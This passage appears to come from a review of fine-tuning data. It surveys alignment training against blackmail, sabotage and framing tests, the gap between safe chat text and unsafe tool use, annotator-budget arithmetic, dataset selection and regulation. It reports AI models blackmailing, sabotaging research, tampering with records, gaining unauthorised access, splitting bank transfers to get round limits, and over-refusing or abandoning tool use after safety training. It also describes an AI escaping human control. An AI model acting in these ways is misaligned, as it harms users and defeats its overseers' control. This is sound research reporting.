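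Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced misaligned choices from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Selecting responses by their score from Anthropic's preference model, which predicts what people would prefer, worked even less well. The team suspects that the preference model was poor at recognizing proper conduct in such situations.

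The small improvement is surprising, because the inputs closely matched the tests and every transcript showed the right action. One example suggests that the responses contained too little ethical reasoning. In it, an assistant that plans ship repairs declines a suggestion in staff emails to sabotage a rival system before the two are compared. Most of its reasoning is about its goals and the danger the rival poses to them, and only a sentence or two explains why sabotage would be wrong. Since SFT trains on every token, a model trained on this response gets much more practice at reasoning about threats to its goals than at weighing the ethics.

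*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related failure in which removing harmful actions from synthetic agent data did not remove the misalignment that the data caused.

Kutasov and colleagues next changed how they generated the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up an assistant's role. They removed these instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to be transparent and to admit uncertainty about the right course. The model could object openly to an unjust rule but had to leave the final decision to people.

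The responses now discussed ethics at more length. In one, the assistant faces an unfair performance measure and could alter the data behind it. It calls the measure inadequate, notes that changing the data would be falsification, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. Training on responses like this one cut misaligned choices to about 3%. The team repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Increasing the dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate further, to about 1%.

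The reasoning in these datasets is the explanation in the assistant's visible response. The team had turned off extended thinking, the private reasoning that some models write before they answer.

The team also changed the training prompts. They added an instruction telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, paired it with well-behaved responses, and misalignment fell further. Presumably the model had to learn to behave well even when the prompt encouraged it not to.

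### Advice to users facing a dilemma

A model trained on scenarios so close to the tests may pass them without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset with quite different inputs, which they call "difficult advice". Here the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice in a chat, without using tools. The procedure was:

1. The team divides Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, into sections.
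2. For each section, Claude invents situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and rewrites it.
5. Claude writes a first response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the whole exchange next to the relevant section and rewrites the response to fit it better.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks Claude how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can authorise a response, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold because it lacks the details of the grid and the decision belongs to several groups. It suggests automating only actions that are easy to reverse and looking for ways to speed up approval.

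Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, about 28 times as much data. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses selected for the right action | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | 1% |
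| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

(The post's introduction says that the advice data reduced the rate to zero, but its comparison with the 19% result implies about 1%.)

Omitting the prompt rewriting made no clear difference, since 2% is within the margin of error. The rewriting was meant to make the users sound more human, because the drafts tended to be long and tidy, and the users in them introduced themselves by name. Studies of generated prompts have found similar faults. But the tests are also invented scenarios, so they can't show whether more realistic prompts would improve the model's behaviour with real users.

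Omitting the response rewriting removed nearly all of the benefit, even though the model that wrote the first drafts was already instructed to follow the constitution. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the responses and was also the model being trained, so the gain can't be explained by a stronger teacher. As in self-distillation, the teacher had an advantage because its context included a document that the student's didn't.

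Responses from a different writer might have taught the lesson more strongly, but they might also have done more damage to the model's other abilities. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of responses with the same content, one rewritten by Claude and the other by the student, a Qwen model. Claude's version taught two target traits more strongly, but the student kept more of its accuracy on science questions when trained on its own version.

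### Similar inputs or better outputs?

With weaker responses, the test-like scenarios gave 15% and the advice gave 19%. With better responses, both gave 1% to 3%. On these tests, response quality mattered much more than how closely the prompts resembled the test. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in size and their responses came from different procedures.

The advice data had a clearer advantage beyond the three tests. Anthropic's automated assessment covers a wider range of misbehaviour, and on an older version of it, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Training on test-like scenarios had improved the test score more than it improved the models' behaviour in general.

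Released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

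Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as right answers. Another possibility is that its variety helps, since advice about copyright disputes and power grids covers more subjects than scenarios built to one plan. Applying the same rewriting step to both sets of prompts would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a dataset can determine what a model does in situations the dataset doesn't contain. That is more useful than a close match to the test for a developer who can't list every situation an agent will meet.

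### Teaching the constitution through documents

The team also taught the constitution through synthetic documents, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories. Training a pretrained model on a large set of them, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models had only light chat training afterwards, so their starting rate was higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than question-and-answer chats with the same information. The researchers suspect that chats about unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make things up, the effect Gekhman and colleagues had found with factual questions.

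*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) provides further evidence that earlier training affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. Two models had identical alignment fine-tuning but adopted different values because they had first trained on documents about different behaviour specifications.

A second laboratory, OpenAI, got a less encouraging result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs choose the right action with one trained on documents in which AIs misbehave and one trained on neither. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. Their average scores did not differ significantly on agent tests for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. In a chat version of the blackmail test, however, the model trained on good examples behaved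 better than the one trained on bad examples.

A lack of data is unlikely to be the explanation, since 14 million tokens of stories made a difference at Anthropic. But OpenAI's documents were a different kind from Anthropic's, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which might have built on them. Its results still show that stories about good AIs alone can't be relied on to fix an agent's behaviour.

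Gains from early training are useful only if they survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a small model through reinforcement learning, and those that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others. This was a mild test, because the reinforcement learning itself aimed at harmlessness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a harder test, in which tool-using agents were trained for safety and then for helpfulness alone. The agents kept 84% of the safety gains.

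### Adding tools that the task doesn't need

Another experiment, which used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, kept the users' requests the same but changed other parts of the input. The original training tasks were chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into helping, usually with no system prompt or a short one. The team added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present.

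With these tasks in the mix, the model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The post describes the difference as small but significant in the detailed results, but as a substantial reduction in the introduction. Because the team changed the tool definitions and system prompts together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. It suggests that changing the text around a request is an easy way to widen coverage, since part of the gap between chat and agent inputs lies in that text.

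### How far the evidence reaches

One company ran all the main experiments, using its own models, constitution and tests. Most of the models were small or mid-sized. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that a perfect score on their tests doesn't guarantee safety in every situation.

The experimental models had an advantage over newer ones because their pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, which newer models may have learned about. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation, but a high score on such a well-known test is now weak evidence. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the published scenario with four current models, and all of them refused cleanly under ordinary prompting. It concludes that a real test needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

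Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for such scenarios and found new failures in Claude and in other companies' models, including secret changes to a project and tampering with company records. Because they used 20 runs per model and chose scenarios that produced failures, their results show that the problems exist but not how common they are. Anthropic has also reported that its pre-release audits did not detect the misalignment behind several real incidents in which later Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests.

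### Safe text and unsafe tool calls

Independent studies confirm that a model that behaves safely in chat may still use tools unsafely. The most direct comparison is to give a model the same request with and without tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this with bank transfers in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get round the limit.

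Without tools, Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in what it wrote. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. When asked to move $2,000 as an "internal correction", the model refused in chat but made two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool. The right answer was the same both times, so this is covariate shift, caused by adding a tool to the input.

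According to the abstract, both models followed the rules perfectly in text, but in the results the other model, Mistral 7B, gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases. Both models are old, and the study covers a single task. Refusing is also easier without a tool, because the model couldn't make the transfer anyway.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six more recent models in areas such as medicine, finance and law. They counted how often a model made a forbidden tool call but refused the harmful request in its final message. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs, or 5%. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it had made a forbidden call.

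Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after all the tool calls had finished, so a model could have looked up private data, recognised the problem and then refused to pass it on. The lookup still broke the rules, and with a tool that deletes records or sends money, a refusal afterwards would come too late.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed far safer than the other five models. With a neutral prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. But in 74% of its runs it made no tool call at all. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Most of Claude's lead therefore came from not using tools, which is safe but would make it a poor agent if it also did this on legitimate requests.

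### Safety data that makes an agent less useful

Adding agent examples to the training data can produce the same problem. AgentAlign is a dataset of 18,749 pairs that combines refusals of harmful requests with examples of ordinary tool use. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on it:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
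| Safe responses to harmful agent requests | 44% | 91% |
| Multi-step tool use (BFCL) | 64% | 17% |
| Calling the right tools (API-Bank) | 86% | 65% |

Sun and colleagues report that the model became too cautious and largely stopped calling tools. AgentAlign had found little loss of usefulness, but it measured usefulness on the harmless requests in a safety benchmark, while BFCL checks whether a series of calls leaves a simulated system in the correct state. AgentAlign's dataset contains both harmful and harmless requests, so covering both kinds was not enough to preserve tool use. Sun and colleagues tested one small model and did not train on the harmless examples alone, so the loss could come from the refusals, the examples of tool use or the fine-tuning itself.

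Sun and colleagues' main finding is that, in seven models, the rate of safe responses to the same harmful requests rose by 9 to 52 percentage points after the agent had completed 20 ordinary tasks. Compounding errors might be expected to have the opposite effect. Most safety tests present the harmful request at the start of a session, when these agents are least safe, so the scores may not describe later behaviour. They recommend letting an agent complete five to ten routine tasks before it meets real users, which raised safety in their experiments with little effect on tool use.

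Newer training methods try to give agents an option besides refusing and complying. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one that trains agents in an isolated environment to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Confirmation matters for requests such as a large bank transfer, which may be legitimate but is hard to undo.

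## Choosing, checking and accepting a dataset

A team with a fixed budget has to split it between labeling more inputs and collecting more labels per input. Suppose annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and the team can afford 3,000 labels. It could label 3,000 inputs once each, or label 1,000 inputs three times each and take the majority answer.

### New inputs or repeated labels

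If the annotators' mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 89.6\%$$

and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. By the rule for random errors, an input whose label is wrong with probability $r$ is worth $(1-2r)^2$ correctly labelled ones. The 3,000 single-labelled inputs are therefore worth about 1,080 correct ones, and the 1,000 triple-labelled inputs about 630. Tripling the labels on each input cuts the number of inputs needed by only about 1.7 times, so new inputs are the better purchase when they cost nothing.

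Inputs such as blood samples or medical scans can cost far more than a label. If a label costs $1 and an input costs $c$ dollars, a dataset worth 1,000 correctly labelled inputs costs

$$\frac{1000\,(c+k)}{(1-2r_k)^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of labels per input and $r_k$ the error rate of their majority:

| Price of one input | One label each | Three labels each | Five labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
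| Free | $2,800 | $4,800 | $6,400 |
| $3 | $11,100 | $9,600 | $10,200 |
| $10 | $30,600 | $20,700 | $19,200 |

Three labels become cheaper than one when an input costs more than about $1.70, and five become cheaper than three at about $5.10.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) tested whether to buy more labels per input or more inputs in *Get Another Label?*, using 12 datasets and simulated annotators who were right only 60% of the time. When an input cost three times as much as a label, buying five labels per input beat buying one on 11 datasets and tied on the other. Repeated labels sometimes won even when inputs were free, which the rule does not predict. This happened when there were already so many examples that adding more barely improved accuracy, so cleaner labels helped more.

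A better training method can get more out of data with only one label per input. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) train a model on such data, use its predictions to estimate how reliable each annotator is, and retrain with those estimates built into the loss. They prove that when inputs are free, labelling each one once is the best choice if annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. In their experiments it was also best at much lower accuracies, including with real crowd workers' labels for everyday photographs. But the method judges annotators partly by their agreement with the model, so annotators who share a mistake that the model has learned will look reliable.

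Other kinds of task show similar results. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a search model given a fixed number of relevance labels ranked results better when the labels covered more queries. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examines how well a few annotators' votes predict the rest of a panel's. On one set of emotion ratings, the second extra vote on an item improved the predictions less than half as much as the first. Spreading the budget over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14.

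A team that buys repeated labels should choose which items get them. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, models averaged 73.7% accuracy when the extra labels were spread evenly, and 79.5% when the labels went to items whose answers were uncertain according to both the existing votes and a trained model. Choosing items by annotator disagreement alone is risky. In a simple version of that method, most of the labels went to a small set of disputed items, and items on which the first few annotators had agreed on the wrong answer were never labeled again.

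### When annotators make the same mistakes

The figures of 89.6% and 94.2% assume that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all the annotators misread the same 10% of inputs, and that each errs independently on a ninth of the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 90%. Labeling new inputs doesn't help either, because the same annotators will misread a tenth of those too. The money is better spent on clearer instructions or on an expert who doesn't share the mistake.

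Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much such errors reduce the value of a training example. They fine-tuned a small model from Intel to answer multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a request. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, an example was worth 34% to 39% of a correctly labelled one, close to the 36% that the rule predicts. When each wrong label was instead the option most easily confused with the right one, an example was worth only 16%. These results come from single training runs on machine-written messages. The close match with the rule may be partly luck, because the rule is meant for two options and most of the questions had more.

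Shared mistakes are a particular problem when the annotators are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

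Voting therefore helps less than one would expect from the number of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The inclusion of weak models could explain that shortfall on its own. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is better evidence of shared mistakes.

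### How many examples fine-tuning needs

Researchers have argued for years over whether a small, carefully chosen SFT set can replace a large one for chat models. The best-known small set is LIMA (2023), which has 1,000 pairs. According to *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and LIMA's creators wrote the other 250. LIMA's strong results supported the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) summarises this as the view that a pretrained model already has most of its abilities and that later training mainly selects a style and a few kinds of behaviour.

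Later projects extended the idea to reasoning and agents. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the LIMO team had three reasoning models solve 2,125 maths problems, kept the best solution to each, and trained on the top 800. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to bring out reasoning, and that adding more can hurt.

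*LIMI* (2025) used an even smaller dataset of 78 examples of agents at work. The resulting model scored 73.5% on a benchmark of agent tasks, while a model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. (The paper calls this a gain of 53.7 percentage points, but it is 25.7 points, or about 54% in relative terms.) The two datasets differ in content as well as size, so the comparison can't show that a small dataset is better in itself. A model trained on a third dataset, with only 260 examples, scored 39.2%.

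Studies that vary the size while keeping the source fixed are more informative, but their results conflict. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) trained student models on a teacher's reasoning and found that scores kept rising beyond 1,000 examples and had not levelled off at 500,000. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared training on 10,000 random examples with training on the full datasets they came from, which held 52,000 to 100,000 examples. The random examples gave average scores 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than the full datasets on one model, but 0.7 to 2.7 points higher on the other.

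Careful filtering can do better than random cuts. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), a selected tenth of the data beat the whole in nearly every evaluation. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) filtered and combined two well-known SFT mixtures by quality and type of task. The new mixture outperformed both sources but was only 14% smaller than one and 27% smaller than the other, which supports removing bad examples rather than keeping only a thousand.

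These findings probably differ because the value of another example depends on what it adds. A thousand pairs may be enough to teach a tone or bring out a skill the model already has. Beyond that, additional good worked solutions still give the model useful practice, but additional mediocre answers to familiar questions mostly repeat what it has seen or teach it bad habits.

Many selection methods favour difficult examples, on the theory that a model learns more from them. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five measures of difficulty on three question-answering datasets and found that random selection was often as good or better. They also grouped each dataset into clusters of similar examples and measured how much the mix of clusters in each selection differed from the mix in the full dataset. Selections that differed more tended to produce less accurate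 models, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

Pandia and colleagues' own method selects n examples by dividing the data into n clusters and taking one example from each. It did about as well as random selection on the three datasets. On Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of task, it beat every other method when the selection was small. However, even a selection that perfectly represents the collected data leaves out anything that was never collected.

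A team with one task in mind can instead look for training examples that resemble a few samples of that task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to do this for selections of 500 to 10,000 examples. The most reliable measure of resemblance used gradients, and it helped most with small selections. Random subsets often matched or beat popular methods, especially as the selections grew. Anyone selling or proposing a selection method should therefore have to show that it beats a random subset of the same size.

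OpenAI's fine-tuning guide suggests a cheap way to decide whether to buy more data. The team trains once on all its examples and once on half, then assumes that doubling the full dataset would add about as much as going from half to all did. Khan and Misri's results show that this estimate is rough. Their accuracy rose by 0.4 points when they went from 5% to 10% of their data, by 5.2 points from 10% to 20%, and by about 2 points from 50% to 100%. Two runs on the same amount of data with different random seeds could differ by 2.3 points, so a team should repeat both the half and full runs before relying on the difference between them.

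### Scoring a dataset against its goal

Clustering can compare a dataset with real inputs or with a larger collection, but the developers of a new product may have neither. GoalCover, which Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, starts from a description of what the model should do. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, describe four steps:

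1. The team states its goal, and a language model asks clarifying questions, such as which medical specialties a system should cover.
2. The language model splits the goal into subgoals. For a system that summarises laws, one might be to preserve sums of money.
3. A model scores every training example against every subgoal, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for a direct demonstration, and explains each score.
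4. Where a subgoal's average score is low, a model turns the explanations into a list of what is missing. It can also write new examples to fill the gap.

With 10,000 examples and ten subgoals, the third step takes 100,000 model calls, which is usually affordable for fine-tuning but not for pretraining.

To test whether the scores detect gaps, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed examples from datasets. For example, they deleted laws that mention money from a set of legal summaries, and questions about the heart from a medical set. Across six such removals, they reported that the score for the affected subgoal fell by an average of 25.6%, compared with 2.1% for the others, although the six falls listed in the paper average 31.9%. The affected subgoal's score changed most in every case.

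This test is easy because the researchers chose what to delete by searching for words such as "hospital" and "medicare". A program that counted those words would also have detected the gap. Real gaps can be subtler. For example, a medical dataset may contain many questions about drugs but none where the right response is to warn against taking two of them together.

An average score also measures the share of relevant examples, not their number. When the researchers deleted the laws about money, the score for healthcare terminology rose from 0.232 to 0.281, although they had added no laws about healthcare. Adding thousands of good examples on another subject would lower the score, even though the dataset would still contain as many laws about healthcare. Counting the examples that score above some threshold would avoid this problem.

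The training result is more encouraging, with some reservations. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise financial reports, and a GPT-5 model scored the summaries from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original reports | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Reports selected by GoalCover | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Machine-written examples | 2,209 | 4.02 |
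| Selected reports plus machine-written examples | 6,584 | 4.20 |

This result came from reinforcement learning, so it may not carry over to SFT. The team also did not train on 4,375 randomly chosen reports for comparison, and random subsets have often done surprisingly well. The benefit of the machine-written examples is doubtful too. Across the paper's ten types of report, adding these examples to the selected ones raised the score for one type, left three unchanged and lowered six.

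A larger concern is that GoalCover relies on language models throughout. Models judged which examples were relevant, and the final score is the same reward the model was trained to maximise. Some of the improvement could come from learning what the judge scores highly. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known right answers. For GoalCover, that would mean having people score a few hundred examples and comparing their scores with the judge's.

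### How many examples to check

Random sampling is a poor way to cover rare cases. Suppose that one request in 10,000 mentions a medical emergency. The chance that 10,000 random requests include none is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10000} \approx 37\%$$

If one request in 10,000 involves an emergency, a random sample needs about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one emergency, and about 157,000 to have the same chance of including at least ten. A service with a million requests a day would receive about 100 emergencies daily. Its developers have to look for such cases deliberately, by searching logs, asking specialists or writing examples themselves.

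Sampling works much better for estimating how many labels are wrong. If a fraction $r$ of the labels in a large dataset are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen labels is $(1-r)^{300}$, which is about 5% when $r=1\%$. A team that checks 300 labels and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For $n$ randomly chosen labels with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is about $3/n$.

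Acceptance sampling sets a rule for accepting or rejecting a supplier's dataset based on the number of errors in a sample of its labels. A rule that allows no errors in 300 labels needs few checks, but it rejects many good datasets. A dataset with an error rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. If the rule instead allowed up to five errors in about 1,050 labels, that dataset would pass 57% of the time. Both rules reject a dataset with a 1% error rate about 95% of the time.

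The team has to fix the number of checks beforehand, because the stated confidence no longer holds if it keeps checking until the figures look acceptable. Lin and colleagues' auditing method avoids this problem because its intervals remain valid whenever the auditor stops. The bound also depends on how many wrong labels the checker notices. If the checker notices only 80% of them, finding no errors in 300 checks puts the upper bound on the true error rate at about 1.25%. The checker will never find mistakes that they share with the annotators.

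Wrong labels can also cluster in one kind of request, so a team that needs the same assurance for each of ten kinds has to check about 300 of each, or 3,000 in total. If that is too many, the team can prioritize the kinds where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

### Legal and engineering requirements

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require some developers to make checks of this kind. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The training, validation and test data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. For an eye-screening system, that could mean including photographs taken in dimly lit clinics.

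Developers must also record where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps and ways to fill them. Article 10 also requires them to state what they assume the data measures. Under this rule, the developers of the American hospital algorithm would have had to write down that they were treating cost as a measure of need, and a doctor or statistician could then have questioned that assumption.

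Article 10 sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of examples of a rare case. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed Article 10's duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out the new timetable.

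The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) asks developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For a camera system that finds runways, the domain might be defined by distance, approach angle, light and weather. The developers then have to show that their data covers the whole domain and that its distribution resembles that of the inputs the system will receive. In use, the system has to monitor whether its inputs are still inside the domain.

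Covering the domain can conflict with matching real frequencies. A random sample of landings has realistic frequencies but may contain almost none in heavy snow. A dataset with equal numbers of landings in every kind of weather covers snow well, but snow is far more common in it than in normal service. A team can collect extra snowy landings for training and then use importance weights to estimate the average error in normal service.

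Even a well-defined domain is hard to cover. Six conditions with five levels each have $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, more than many datasets have examples. Engineers often settle for covering every pair of levels from different conditions, such as snow with a steep approach. There are 375 such pairs and each image covers 15, so 25 well-chosen images could in principle cover them all. But 25 images are far too few to train on, and they could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as snow, low sun and a pale runway. Listing the conditions is also much easier for a runway camera than for a chat model, whose users can type anything.

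### Retraining after release

No check before release will find every gap, so most teams keep collecting examples afterwards. OpenAI's guide recommends adding examples of the right behaviour wherever a fine-tuned model still does badly. Replaying real conversations through a new model can help find those weaknesses.

Users' complaints are a convenient source of new examples, but people complain only about errors they notice. They may complain about a clumsy but correct answer about a drug and miss a confident wrong one. A random sample of all requests, with outputs that someone has checked, is more representative. A system's decisions can also limit which outcomes its builders see. For example, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so retraining on its own records won't correct wrong rejections unless the bank sometimes approves such applicants as a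 test.

In his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano analysed when continual retraining is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that people care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A model in such a situation may get unfamiliar inputs wrong, but those inputs then enter the training data with the right outputs, and the model improves before its mistakes do much harm in total.

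Online learning theory makes the argument more exact. If $f_t$ is the model in use at step $t$ and $\ell_t$ its loss there, a good online method guarantees

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f_t) \;\le\; \min_f \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f) + \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T}$$

The regret is the total extra loss compared with the best single model chosen in hindsight. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the last term shrinks towards zero, no matter how the inputs change over time. DAgger's guarantee uses the same kind of result. The proofs cover simple classes of model. For deep networks, the argument relies on experience that retraining usually works.

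Retraining of this kind fixes input coverage but not output fidelity. The loss in the formula depends on the recorded outputs, so retraining can't remove a mistake that the people supplying those outputs keep making. This is partly why Christiano uses the low-stakes case, which sets aside the danger of rare disasters and leaves the problem of supplying good enough feedback.

A single error can sometimes do damage that later training can't undo. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, retrains once a week, and always fails on a new kind of request that makes up one in 10,000. It will make about 700 mistakes before the first repair. Users lose a little time if each mistake is a badly formatted table, but the losses are permanent if each is a bank transfer to a thief. Christiano's most serious example is an AI system that uses one opportunity to put itself beyond human control, after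 which nobody could retrain it. For actions like these, developers need to find the dangerous inputs before release or prevent the system from acting without a person's approval.
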